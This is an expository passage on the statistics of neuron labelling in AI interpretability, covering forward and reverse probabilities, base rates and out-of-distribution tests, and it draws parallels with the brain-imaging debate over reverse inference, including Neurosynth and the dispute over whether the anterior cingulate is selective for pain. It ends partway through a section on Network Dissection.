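# Reverse inference in neuron labelling: when "fires on X" does not mean "represents X"

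## From "this unit fires on X" to "this unit represents X"

Neuron labelling means attaching a short description, such as "dogs" or "Arabic script", to one part of an artificial neural network, based on the inputs that activate it. Training sets the network's millions or billions of numbers, rather than a person writing them by hand, so researchers use labels to try to work out afterwards what some of those numbers do. Inferring that a concept was present because the part was active is a reverse inference. The term comes from brain imaging, where researchers have argued since 2006 over inferring a mental process from an active brain region.

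### Units, activations and labels

A network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers, each made up of many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and passes on a single number, its activation. Many networks replace negative sums with zero, so a neuron's activation can be zero on most inputs. A neuron fires on an input if its activation for that input is above zero.

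Neurons are the most familiar units to label, but researchers label others too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function that gives one number per input. This includes a channel of an image network (one pattern detector applied at every position in the picture) and a sparse feature. Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many.

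To label a neuron in a language model, a researcher might run 100,000 passages of ordinary text through the model and rank them by the neuron's highest activation in each. The first twenty are its top-activating examples. If all twenty mention dogs, including a shelter notice about a spaniel, a vet's column on puppy vaccines and a complaint about barking, the researcher labels the neuron "dogs" and from then on calls it the dog unit. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* automated this step, using GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model.

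### Three readings of "represents"

The label literally describes only twenty passages, but people who use it usually mean more. "This unit represents dogs" can mean that the unit fires when dogs come up. It can mean that the unit fires only when dogs come up, so its firing is good evidence of dogs. Or it can mean that the network uses the unit's activity as a sign of dogs, so changing that activity would change how the network responds to dogs.

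The claims behind a label can be true or false independently, and some researchers test them separately. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied sparse features in a one-layer language model. For each feature they examined in detail, they tried to show that the context is usually present when the feature is on, that the feature is usually on when the context is present, and that the feature affects the model's output in a way that fits the context. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) combine the two claims about firing into the single claim that the unit activates on "all and only" the strings that fall under the label. They test separately how the model uses the unit, by changing the unit's activation and observing the output.

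Some criteria for representation don't require evidence that the network uses the concept. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a common practical criterion, under which a neuron represents a concept if its activation can classify that concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also requires that raising or suppressing the unit's activity change the behaviour associated with the concept. This stricter test is useful because researchers can often recover information from a network's activity that the network doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats this gap as basic to the field. In a simple example from OpenAI, a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could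 be adding one to a count of sentences. The label "full stops" would be equally accurate for both.

A list of top-activating examples bears on only part of one of the three readings. It is evidence about how often dogs are present when the unit fires strongly, but it leaves out weak firing and passages on which the unit stayed silent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out that a sparse "harmful requests" feature might miss most harmful requests, and that nobody could tell this from the requests it caught. The list also gives no evidence about how the network uses the unit, since nobody has yet changed anything in the network.

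Even for strong firing, several descriptions may fit the same twenty items. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a family of neurons in an image classifier. Many of the images that most excite one of these neurons show clocks, and a researcher who saw only these might well have labelled it "clocks". But plain computer-drawn curves also excited the neurons, by up to 24 standard deviations above the average for ordinary images, so "curves" is the better label. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a similar choice for a neuron in another image network. Its high-activation images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". When they tested each description, the neuron activated at a rate of 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat.

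Oikarinen and colleagues use a toy case to show why the top of the list is not enough to settle such a choice. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a "pets" unit fires on the first three. Both "animal" and "pet" are true of those three pictures. Only the bear, the monkey and the flamingo distinguish the two labels, because they are animals but the unit does not fire on them.

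### Forward and reverse probability

We can state the difference precisely with two conditional probabilities. The forward probability, P(fires | X), is how often the unit fires when concept X is present. The reverse probability, P(X | fires), is how often X is present when the unit fires. A unit that "fires when dogs come up" has a high forward probability for dogs, and one that "fires only on dogs" has a high reverse probability.

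Bayes' rule connects them. The share of all passages that both mention dogs and make the unit fire is P(fires | dog) × P(dog). Counting the same passages from the other side gives P(dog | fires) × P(fires). The two products are equal, so

P(dog | fires) = P(fires | dog) × P(dog) / P(fires)

and, since every firing happens either on a dog passage or on some other passage,

P(fires) = P(fires | dog) × P(dog) + P(fires | not dog) × P(not dog).

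Unlike the forward probability, the reverse probability depends on the base rate P(dog), the share of passages that mention dogs.

Suppose the dog unit fires on 90% of passages that mention dogs and 1% of other passages, and that 0.5% of passages mention dogs. Of the 100,000 passages, 500 then mention dogs, and the unit fires on 450 of them. It also fires on 995 of the 99,500 other passages. That makes 1,445 firings, of which 450 are on dog passages, so P(dog | fires) is about 31%.

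A missed instance is a case where the concept is present but the unit does not fire. There are 50 here, a tenth of the dog passages, and this rate is one minus the forward probability. An unexplained firing is a case where the unit fires but the labelled concept is absent. There are 995, or 69% of all firings, and this share is one minus the reverse probability. Someone who tested the label only on dog passages would find the 50 missed instances but none of the unexplained firings.

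Suppose the researcher instead builds a test set of 50,000 dog passages and 50,000 others. The unit fires on 45,000 of the dog passages and 500 of the others, so P(dog | fires) is about 99%. Both of the unit's firing rates are the same as before, so the result differs only because the base rate of dog passages has risen from 0.5% to 50%.

The result changes again if we count only strong firings. If the unit fires strongly on 20% of dog passages and 0.001% of others, then in the original 100,000 passages it fires strongly on 100 dog passages and about one other.

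| Firing in 100,000 passages | On dog passages | On other passages | Share on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| Strong | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| Weak | 350 | 994 | 26% |

The researcher who read twenty top examples and wrote "dogs" described those twenty correctly. The label is right at the top of the activation range but mostly wrong over the whole range. Counting only strong firing makes the label more accurate, but it lowers the forward probability from 90% to 20%, so 400 of the 500 dog passages are missed.

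Bricken and colleagues found a real example, a sparse feature that responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The feature's firing rate must therefore be more than 3,000 times higher on Arabic script than elsewhere, compared with 90 times for the dog unit. When a concept is this rare, a unit needs a ratio in the thousands before its firing is good evidence that the concept is present. The feature also misses some Arabic script: in a random sample, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic-script feature fired in exactly those places.

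Researchers disagree about how much weak firing matters. Bricken and colleagues argue that getting larger activations right matters most because they have larger effects on the output. The argument is strong in a one-layer model, where the effects are close to linear. Cammarata and colleagues weight each firing by its size for a similar reason. Strong responses are a tiny fraction of their curve neuron's firings, but curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of its activation when firings are weighted this way. However, Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations carry only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different. Both findings can hold, because each strong firing may have a larger effect even though strong firings are much rarer. If the dog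 unit's strong firings were each ten times the size of its weak ones, dog passages would account for about 57% of its total activation, up from 31% of its firings. "Dogs" would then fairly describe most of what the unit passes on, but would still be a poor guide to any single firing.

### The same quantity under different names

Papers on labelling borrow terms from information retrieval and medical testing but define them differently. For Huang and colleagues, "precision" is the share of strings under the label on which the neuron fires (the forward probability), and "recall" is the share of firings that fall under the label (the reverse probability). Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) use the two terms the other way round in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*.

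Oikarinen and colleagues trace the swap to what counts as the prediction, so neither usage is a mistake. Precision is the share of predicted firings that happen if the label is used to predict when the unit will fire, and the share of detections that are correct if the unit is used to detect the concept.

| Work | Name for the forward probability | Name for the reverse probability |
|---|---|---|
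| Huang and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Dalal and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Bricken and colleagues | sensitivity | specificity |
| Tian and colleagues | sensitivity | (not measured) |

"Sensitivity" is the least likely of these words to mislead, since work on sparse features and medicine both use it for the forward probability. Tian and colleagues, however, use a feature's activating examples to define the concept instead of a written label. "Specificity" is more likely to mislead. In medicine it means the chance that a test stays negative when the condition is absent. By that definition the dog unit has a specificity of 99%, although its reverse probability is 31%. Huang and colleagues call missed instances Type I errors and unexplained firings Type II errors.

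P(fires | not X), the share of inputs without the concept on which the unit still fires, is easily mistaken for the reverse probability. Dalal and colleagues usefully measured it for neurons in a scene classifier. One neuron labelled "skyscraper" fires on 99% of skyscraper images and on 70% of other images, though the second figure falls to 0.9% when they count only activations above 60% of the neuron's maximum. But they misread this quantity as the chance that a detection is wrong. Their "buffet" neuron exceeds 20% of its maximum on about 12% of images without a buffet, and they infer that at most about 12% of detections at that level are wrong. This doesn't follow if buffets are rare. Suppose one image in a hundred shows a buffet and the neuron responds to every one of them. In 1,000 images it then fires on 10 buffets and about 122 other scenes, so about 92% of its detections are wrong.

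### What counts as an out-of-distribution test

A label written from one set of inputs may hold only for that set. OpenAI concedes that its own labels describe a correlation, so even high-scoring ones could do very poorly on another kind of text. An out-of-distribution test checks a label on inputs drawn differently from those used to write it. Fresh passages from the same corpus guard against a label that fits twenty passages by luck, but they do not qualify because they share the corpus's base rates and coincidences. Similarly, if most clear curves in an image dataset belong to clocks, most will in a new sample from it too.

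Huang and colleagues show that a fresh sample may reveal little. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". They describe OpenAI's scoring method as using ten passages, five with top activations and five random. If a fraction p of passages contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − (1 − p)^5, or about 5p when p is small. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance is about 0.5%, so the score will nearly always miss an error that affects half of what the label covers.

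The simplest out-of-distribution test uses another dataset. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used an annotated collection of scene photographs to label 64 neurons, then searched the web for pictures of each label and ran them through the network. They accepted a label if its neuron fired on at least 80% of the pictures. This tests only the forward probability, and the "skyscraper" neuron passes easily.

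A second kind of test uses newly written text. Tian and colleagues give a language model fifteen passages that activate a feature, have it write ten similar ones, and count how many of those make the feature fire. For a watermelon feature, the real passages include one about a Densuke watermelon priced at $600, and the new ones include a sorbet recipe and a birthday eating contest.

A test can also use text chosen to expose errors in the label. Huang and colleagues assemble two sets of sentences for each neuron. The first contains words and phrases that fall under the label, to find cases where the neuron fails to fire when it should. For the second, they search a large corpus for text that makes the neuron fire and check whether it falls under the label, to find firings the label doesn't explain.

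All of these tests change the mix of inputs, so a reverse probability measured on one of them applies only to that test set, as the dog unit's 99% applied only to the half-dog set. To estimate how likely X is when the unit fires on ordinary text, a researcher has to combine the two firing rates from the test with the base rate of X there, using Bayes' rule. Even the firing rates may shift, because the inputs without X differ from one dataset to another. Dalal and colleagues found that a neuron labelled "central reservation" fired on 85% of web images without one, but on only 45% of such images in the scene collection.

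## The brain-imaging debate over reverse inference

Brain-imaging researchers argued over how to interpret activity in a brain region long before anyone labelled the neurons of a language model. Their main tool, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), measures changes in blood oxygen, a rough sign of how active each part of the brain is. In a typical experiment, volunteers in a scanner do a task that the researcher expects to engage some mental process, such as reading or feeling pain. The researcher then looks for regions that are more active during this task than during a comparison task.

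### The inference Poldrack named

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of reasoning from brain activity back to cognitive processes. A researcher finds region Z active during a new task. Earlier studies found Z active during tasks that seemed to engage process X, so the researcher concludes that the new task engages X too. Poldrack called this reverse inference. It is not deductively valid, because other processes might also activate Z. It would be valid only if Z were active when, and only when, X was engaged.

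One of Poldrack's examples was a study in which people could punish partners who had cheated them in an economic game. The dorsal striatum, a region that responds to rewards, was active during effective punishment, and the researchers inferred that punishing is rewarding. Another team scanned rats, found more activity in the striatum during nursing than after cocaine, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine". Poldrack admitted that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, used the same reasoning to explain activity that nobody had predicted.

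The practice reached a wider public in November 2007, when the *New York Times* ran an opinion piece about the brain scans of voters who looked at pictures of presidential candidates. Poldrack's lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, quote several of its interpretations. Men who saw the Democratic candidates had activity in the medial orbital prefrontal cortex, which the writers took as a sign of emotional connection. Pictures of Fred Thompson raised activity in the inferior frontal cortex, which the writers linked to empathy. People who disliked John Edwards had a more active insula when they saw him, which the writers interpreted as disgust.

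Three days later the newspaper printed a letter from 17 neuroscientists, Poldrack among them. They wrote that a brain region typically takes part in many mental states, so nobody can definitively tell from activity in one region whether a person is anxious or feels connected to a candidate. The article had treated amygdala activity as a sign of anxiety, for instance, although arousal and positive emotions also activate the amygdala. They also objected that the results had apparently not been peer-reviewed, and that the article gave too little detail for anyone to check them.

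In 2011, another opinion piece in the same newspaper described brain scans of 16 young people, taken while they heard and watched a ringing iPhone. Their insulas were active, and the writer concluded that they loved their phones. Four years earlier, insula activity had been taken as a sign of disgust for a politician. Poldrack and 44 colleagues replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies, and that in studies of decision making its activity is associated more often with negative emotions than with positive ones.

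### Testing Broca's area

The letters show that activity in one region can't establish which process is under way, but it might still be decent evidence. To find out how good, Poldrack examined one of the best-known pairings in neuroscience, between language and Broca's area. This area lies in the left inferior frontal cortex, part of the region that the 2007 article had linked to empathy.

He used BrainMap, a database that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point that an earlier study had found active for both the sound and the meaning of words. He then counted how many language comparisons and how many other comparisons had reported activity inside the cube.

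| | Active in the cube | Not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 869 |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 |

The cube was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3, so activity in the cube multiplies the odds that language is involved by that amount. With a prior probability of 0.5, the odds go from 1:1 to 2.3:1 and the probability rises to 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

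Poldrack calls the ratio between the two rates selectivity, and a high forward probability doesn't compensate for a low ratio. A region that was active in every language comparison and in 44% of the others would also have a Bayes factor of 2.3. The dog unit in the previous section had a Bayes factor of 90 but still fired mostly on passages without dogs, because dogs were rare.

A prior of 0.5 is also high, since language comparisons make up only 27% of the database. Of the 365 comparisons with activity in the cube, 166 (45%) were about language. With a prior of 10%, the probability of language processing after seeing activity would be about 20%. Poldrack notes that priors are usually low, because researchers mostly use reverse inference when they did not design the task to engage the process.

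Smaller regions supported stronger inferences. A cube 4 mm wide around the same point had a Bayes factor of 4.5, compared with 2.4 at 12 mm and 1.7 at 40 mm. Broca's area, as defined in a standard brain atlas, has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so inferences from the whole area are probably weaker than the one Poldrack tested. However, all of these cubes were centred on a point chosen for its response to language, and shrinking a region around another point might strengthen the inference less.

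Poldrack himself pointed out weaknesses in the counts. BrainMap sorts studies into broad classes such as "language", "attention" and "memory", while psychologists usually want to infer something narrower. The database also covers only part of the literature, and the selection of studies could bias the rates.

### Henson's forward inference

In the same journal issue, the neuroscientist Richard Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, proposed a way to learn about the mind from scans without selective regions. Suppose that two experimental conditions differ in some mental process according to one theory but not according to its rival. If the conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, the result favours the first theory, largely regardless of which regions make up the patterns.

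His example is a dispute about memory. People who recognise a word sometimes remember the moment they saw it, and sometimes just know that they have seen it. Some psychologists think "remember" and "know" answers reflect stronger and weaker versions of one kind of memory, while others think they reflect two kinds. When Henson and colleagues scanned 11 volunteers, a region in the posterior cingulate, at the back of the brain, was more active for "remember" answers, and one in the right frontal cortex was more active for "know" answers. Both regions were also more active than when people correctly said that a word was new. A single memory signal that varied only in strength should not produce opposite differences in the two regions, so the scans seemed to be evidence for two kinds of memory.

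Henson did not conclude that the right frontal region handles familiarity, which would have been a reverse inference. A follow-up experiment in which volunteers also rated their confidence supported his caution. The region was most active for low-confidence answers, whether the volunteers had judged the word old or new. Its activity seemed to reflect extra checking before an uncertain decision, so a theory with one kind of memory plus a checking step could explain the data after all. Forward inference can therefore help researchers choose between two theories, but the answer may change when someone proposes a third. It also depends on the assumption that a process uses the same regions across conditions of an experiment.

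Later writers mostly use "forward inference" in a simpler sense, to mean reasoning from a mental process to the activity it produces. This sense corresponds to the forward probability, and it is the one used in the rest of this section.

### Neurosynth's maps

Poldrack's calculation covered one region and one process. Neurosynth, which the psychologist Tal Yarkoni created and described with Poldrack and others in 2011, automated the counting for the whole brain. According to Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a program extracts the coordinates of every activation listed in the tables of published articles. It tags each article with the words that occur in it often, such as "pain" or "emotion". For each word, it then compares the coordinates from articles that use the word with those from articles that don't.

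The website originally offered two maps per word. The "forward inference" map marked places where studies using the word reported activity more consistently than if activations were spread evenly across grey matter. The "reverse inference" map marked places where those studies reported activity more often than other studies did. This second comparison filters out regions that are active in nearly all tasks.

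Both maps displayed Z-scores. A Z-score measures how surprising the data would be if the word and the activity were unrelated, so a high score is good evidence of some association, but the association may be small. Neurosynth's developers have since renamed the maps, calling the old names "a mistake on our part", because an actual reverse inference needs a probability from Bayes' rule. The software can calculate one, as NBCLab's *Appendix II* describes, but someone has to choose the word's prior probability. The developers set it to 0.5 for every word on the website to make words easier to compare.

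The input is also crude. The program cannot distinguish a rise in activity from a fall, and it counts an article as a pain study if the word "pain" appears often enough. The developers rely on the large number of studies to average out such errors.

### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate selective for pain?

The best-known dispute over these maps concerns the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a strip on the inner surface of the brain's frontal lobes. Studies of many different processes report activity there. *The Integration of Negative Affect, Pain, and Cognitive Control* (Shackman, Salomons and colleagues, 2011) found that pain, negative emotion and the control of thought activate an overlapping part of it.

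Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that this apparent confusion came from looking only at forward inference. They took 21 words from Neurosynth, which then covered 10,903 studies, in four groups: pain, executive control, conflict and salience (how much something stands out). Every word was associated with at least some activity in the region on the forward maps, but only the three pain words were associated with much of the region on the reverse maps.

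They then compared "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight evenly spaced points along the region. "Pain" passed their threshold at seven points, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. The highest Z-score for "pain" in the region was 11.98, while the other three terms got no higher than 6.67 anywhere in the brain. When they ranked all of Neurosynth's psychological terms by Z-score, "pain" came first at six of the eight points. They concluded that pain was the best general description of what the region does.

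Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, accepted that parts of the region are preferentially active in pain studies but denied that this makes them selective for pain. Z-scores grow with the number of studies as well as the size of the effect, so a heavily studied topic can have the highest z-score without having the strongest link to the region. Yarkoni compared inferring selectivity from these scores to calling a drug the only treatment for depression because a drug trial with 3,000 patients had a smaller p-value than a therapy trial with 100.

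Yarkoni instead ranked the terms by probability rather than Z-score, keeping the prior at 0.5. At one point in the region, "experiencing" came first at 86%, then "pain" at 82% and "empathic" at 81%. At another, "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned" all ranked above "pain". Lieberman and Eisenberger had avoided ranking by probability because terms with few studies can get inflated probabilities. Yarkoni conceded that such terms give more extreme estimates, but replied that Z-scores don't solve this problem.

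Yarkoni also compared pain with other topics one at a time, using only studies that mentioned one of the two. Pain studies activated the region more often than studies of emotion or touch, but he found no such difference for salience, fear or autonomic control (regulation of functions such as heart rate and sweating). Each test used only a few hundred studies, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Even a real difference might be misleading, because a heated probe reliably causes strong pain in a scanner, while a frightening photograph causes only mild fear.

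#### The choice of rivals

Lieberman and Eisenberger's main comparison left out fear, autonomic control and reward, although other researchers had proposed all three as functions of the region and all three show activity there in Neurosynth. In a reply that Yarkoni quotes, they said they saw fear and autonomic responses, like pain, as a kind of alarm. They said they had used "selective" in a weak sense, to mean that pain activates the region more reliably than the other terms of interest do. They added that Yarkoni's 2011 paper had used the word in this way after comparing only three terms.

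Yarkoni answered that, under their weak sense of selectivity, another team could leave out pain, compare fear with two unrelated processes, and publish a paper saying that the dorsal anterior cingulate is selective for fear. He proposed a stricter definition, in which a region is selective for a function if it has a robust association with that function and a negligible one with all other readily available alternatives, and if the researchers have included the main candidates from the literature. The dorsal anterior cingulate does not meet this definition for pain.

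#### The choice of base rate

The word "pain" appears in only about 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth. With that figure as the prior, the probability that a study mentions pain, given activity at a point in the dorsal anterior cingulate, is 10% or less for most points. With a prior of 50%, the same data give probabilities of about 70% to 90%. For example, a point that gives 75% with the 50% prior has a Bayes factor of 3, which raises a prior of 3.5% to about 10%.

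Lieberman and Eisenberger knew that the even prior was artificial and had warned that a value of 0.82 did not mean an 82% chance. They said they only wanted to know whether the evidence supported a link. Yarkoni replied that a reverse inference is a claim about probability, and that nobody would infer pain from a 5% chance of it, however high the Z-score.

In the 2016 letter *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and eight colleagues, including Poldrack and Yarkoni, checked the figure without relying on word counts. They chose one of the seven points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had called selective for pain and found 647 studies with activity within 8 mm of it. They then sorted the first 240 studies by topic, based on their titles and abstracts. Half were about cognition, 20% about social or emotional processes, and 12% about pain. They added that, in recordings from individual cells, only a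 small minority of neurons in the region had responded to pain.

The critics were right to object to the word "selective", because pain is an unlikely explanation if a researcher knows only that this region was active. But their low probabilities partly reflect what neuroscientists choose to study. Yarkoni points out that the best single guess from activity in the region would be "motor", which appears in about 18% of studies. Even if the activity carried no information, that guess would be right about 18% of the time, which is already higher than the 10% for pain. The 12% that Wager and colleagues found is more than three times the 3.5% of Neurosynth studies that mention pain, so activity there seems to be moderate evidence of pain. Yarkoni accepts that 3.5% may be as unrealistic a prior as 50%, since nobody knows how often people experience pain compared with how often it appears in published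 studies.

### Knowing the task and comparing rivals

Several researchers have defended reverse inference by arguing that scientists usually know much more than which region was active. The psychologist Florian Hutzler argued in 2014 that Poldrack's calculation pools every kind of task, although the researcher knows which task the person was doing. Taking the task into account can raise the probability a good deal. Suppose that, among reading tasks alone, a region is active in 19% of the comparisons that involve a certain process and 2% of those that don't. The Bayes factor is then 9.5 instead of 2.3, and an even prior rises to about 90%. Poldrack had already noted in 2006 that the prior should always depend on the task, and that researchers can raise it by choosing tasks well or by adding behavioural evidence such as response times.

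The philosopher Colin Klein, in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses* (2012), presents reverse inference as a valid argument. If a region performs function F in a certain context, and the region is active in a new case of that same context, then F is occurring. It is hard to know, however, whether two tasks count as the same context. One team saw a region respond more to faces than to houses and concluded that it was a specialised face module. Another team looked at the same contrast and concluded that recognising faces and recognising houses were two versions of one process, which made different demands on the same machinery. More scans of the same kind would not have settled their disagreement about what the tasks had in common.

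Another philosopher, Edouard Machery, also writing in 2014, recommended comparing hypotheses by their likelihoods, meaning how probable each one makes the observed activity. This avoids the trouble with priors. If one theory holds that a task involves language and another holds that it doesn't, activity in Poldrack's cube favours the first by 2.3 to 1, whatever anyone believed beforehand. This is often all a scientist needs, but it only ranks the hypotheses that someone has put forward. At a given point in the brain, pain might have a higher likelihood than conflict or salience but a lower one than fear, which nobody had proposed. Calzavarini and Cevolani discuss the general problem, which philosophers call accepting "the best of a bad lot", in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*.

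Calzavarini and Cevolani also distinguish two forms of reverse inference that critics tend to treat as one: a weak form, which suggests a hypothesis worth testing, and a strong form, which counts as a reason to accept the hypothesis. Having many rival explanations is a serious problem for the strong form, but much less of one for a researcher who only wants to know what to test next.

### Decoding whole patterns

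A different response was to stop relying on single regions. Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* that different mental processes often evoke overlapping patterns of activation. But two patterns can overlap heavily and still differ overall. In decoding, researchers train a statistical model to predict the task or mental state from activity across many points at once, then test it on scans that were not used in training. Poldrack describes several versions, including one that used Neurosynth to predict whether individual volunteers came from a study of working memory, emotion or pain.

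This is an improvement because the test measures how often the reverse inference is correct. But the measured accuracy holds only for the states the researchers included. A decoder trained to tell pain from working memory has to choose one of them, even if the person is frightened and in neither state. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) acknowledges that most decoders had gained accuracy by being specific to one context, and that there was little evidence they worked at new sites, with new experimental designs or in new groups of people.

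Successful decoding also does not show that the brain uses the information the decoder found. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* describes decoding accuracy as a test of the whole model, which does not establish which variables contribute. Even a variable that contributes to the prediction may have no role in the person's behaviour. If people in pain tense their jaws, for example, a decoder could detect pain from activity in the part of the brain that controls the jaw, even though that activity does not contribute to the pain.

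Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, give a more realistic case. Frontal activity tends to be higher on trials where people respond slowly, so it could help to predict slow responses. But the fMRI signal adds up over time, so a region that works for longer will look more active, and the extra activity might result from the delay rather than cause it. Establishing a cause requires changing the brain. Henson suggests checking whether damage to the region, or disruption by magnetic stimulation, impairs performance on the same task.

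### Doubts about the list of processes

All of these methods assume a list of mental processes to infer. Poldrack and Yarkoni think the list is poorly defined. Molecular biologists can look up a protein in a shared database and be sure that two papers refer to the same molecule, but psychologists have no equivalent for "working memory". More than 1,800 papers mention a "working memory task" in their title or abstract, and there are serious doubts about whether at least one popular task of this kind measures working memory at all.

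If the categories are wrong, a region may look unselective even though it does one thing that has no name yet. Klein discusses a region near the bottom of the brain that some researchers call the visual word form area. It also responds when people name pictures or colours, or read braille. Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed in 2005 that the region has a single, more abstract function, which is to integrate sensory and motor information. On that description, activity in the region would always indicate the same process.

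Klein replies that the description is true but nearly useless, because most of the cortex integrates sensory and motor information. He compares the region to a piston in a truck with an engine brake. The piston speeds the truck up or slows it down, depending on the valves. A description that covers both jobs, such as "affects the truck's speed", is true of everything under the hood. So making a label vaguer can almost always account for unexplained firings, but at some point the label no longer rules anything out.

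Data can sometimes help to revise the list of mental processes. Klein describes a 2010 analysis by Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues, who trained a classifier on published activation maps for four supposed components of mental control: working memory, response selection, response inhibition and task switching. Most had fairly distinct patterns, but the classifier was much worse at distinguishing task switching from the others. The researchers gave several possible reasons, including that task switching may not be a separate process. The distinguishable patterns also overlapped considerably, so the analysis did not support assigning any of the four components to its own region.

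### From brain regions to network units

Much the same reasoning applies to artificial networks. When a label is compared with only a few alternatives, a high score can be as misleading for a neuron as it was for the dorsal anterior cingulate. Vague labels are also just as easy to defend.

Measurement is far easier in a language model, though. Wager and colleagues estimate that the dorsal anterior cingulate has about 550 million neurons, and the dispute was over a single word to describe all of them. OpenAI could record every neuron in GPT-2 exactly and give each one its own label. A region missing from the results of an fMRI study may have been active, but too weakly to pass a statistical threshold, whereas a model neuron with an activation of zero was inactive on that input.

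Inputs for a language model are also easy to obtain. Poldrack and Yarkoni argue that the problem of reverse inference is mainly practical, because no single study can compare enough conditions to show that a brain region responds to one process and not to others. A researcher can run a language model on millions of passages, and can write new ones to test which of two labels fits a neuron better. The researcher can also estimate a concept's base rate by counting how often it appears in a sample, at least for text like that sample.

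Neuron labels are also easier to check, because anyone can read a passage that made the dog unit fire and see whether it mentions a dog, whereas nobody can directly observe whether a volunteer in a scanner felt anxious. This advantage is smaller when a label such as "deception" or "uncertainty" is meant to describe what the network is doing, because the text may then be no better proof of the label than a scan is of anxiety.

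Interventions are also more precise in artificial networks than in brains. Brain damage and magnetic stimulation affect many cells at once and differ from person to person. In a network, a researcher can set one unit to a chosen value, keep the input the same, and see what happens to the output. The researcher can therefore test whether the network uses information that a decoder can find.

Researchers have a harder time listing candidate functions for a neuron in a language model than for a brain region. Yarkoni could fault Lieberman and Eisenberger for leaving out fear because Neurosynth has a list of more than 3,000 terms to rank, and because decades of research had already proposed fear as a function of the region. A neuron in a language model usually has no such history. Its label could be any phrase at any level of detail, and the best description may be one that nobody has thought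 of. Running more passages through the model makes the firing rates for "clocks" more precise, but a researcher still has to think of alternative explanations such as "curves".

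## The case for labelling a unit by what activates it

Most neuron labels still come from looking at what activates a unit and naming it, a step that brain-imaging researchers learned to distrust. A good argument for doing this is that a label compresses a unit's activations into a prediction people can use. A table of the dog unit's activations on 100,000 passages is exact, but nobody can read it, and it gives no prediction for the next passage. The word "dogs" is easy to read and gives a prediction for any passage. On this view, a label is good to the extent that it predicts when the unit fires. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, arguing that a label should work as a classifier that separates the passages that activate a unit from those that don't.

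This view has a strong and a modest version. In the strong version, the label that best predicts a unit's firing also describes what the unit represents. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) come close to this position in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. They offer their labels as explanations of a neuron's function, and they choose each label by how well the neuron detects the labelled concept.

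In the modest version, a label is a hypothesis that guides further tests. "Dogs" is the best guess so far, and it helps a researcher decide which passages to write next and which units to alter first. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) take this position in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. They concede that the image regions that activate a neuron don't fully describe its function in the network, but point out that other researchers have learned useful things from such regions alone. This position is close to what Calzavarini and Cevolani call weak reverse inference, which only suggests what to test.

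### Choosing from a fixed list

Early automatic methods labelled units in image networks, choosing each label from a list that people had prepared. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged several image collections in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel, and then scored every channel against 1,197 concepts.

Bau and colleagues found the activation level that a channel exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection of pictures. They enlarged the channel's grid of activations for each picture to the picture's size and kept the region above that level. They then scored the channel on each concept by dividing the area where this region overlapped the region marked with the concept by the total area the two regions covered, with both areas summed over many pictures before dividing. If the highest score was above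 0.04, they called the channel a detector of that concept.

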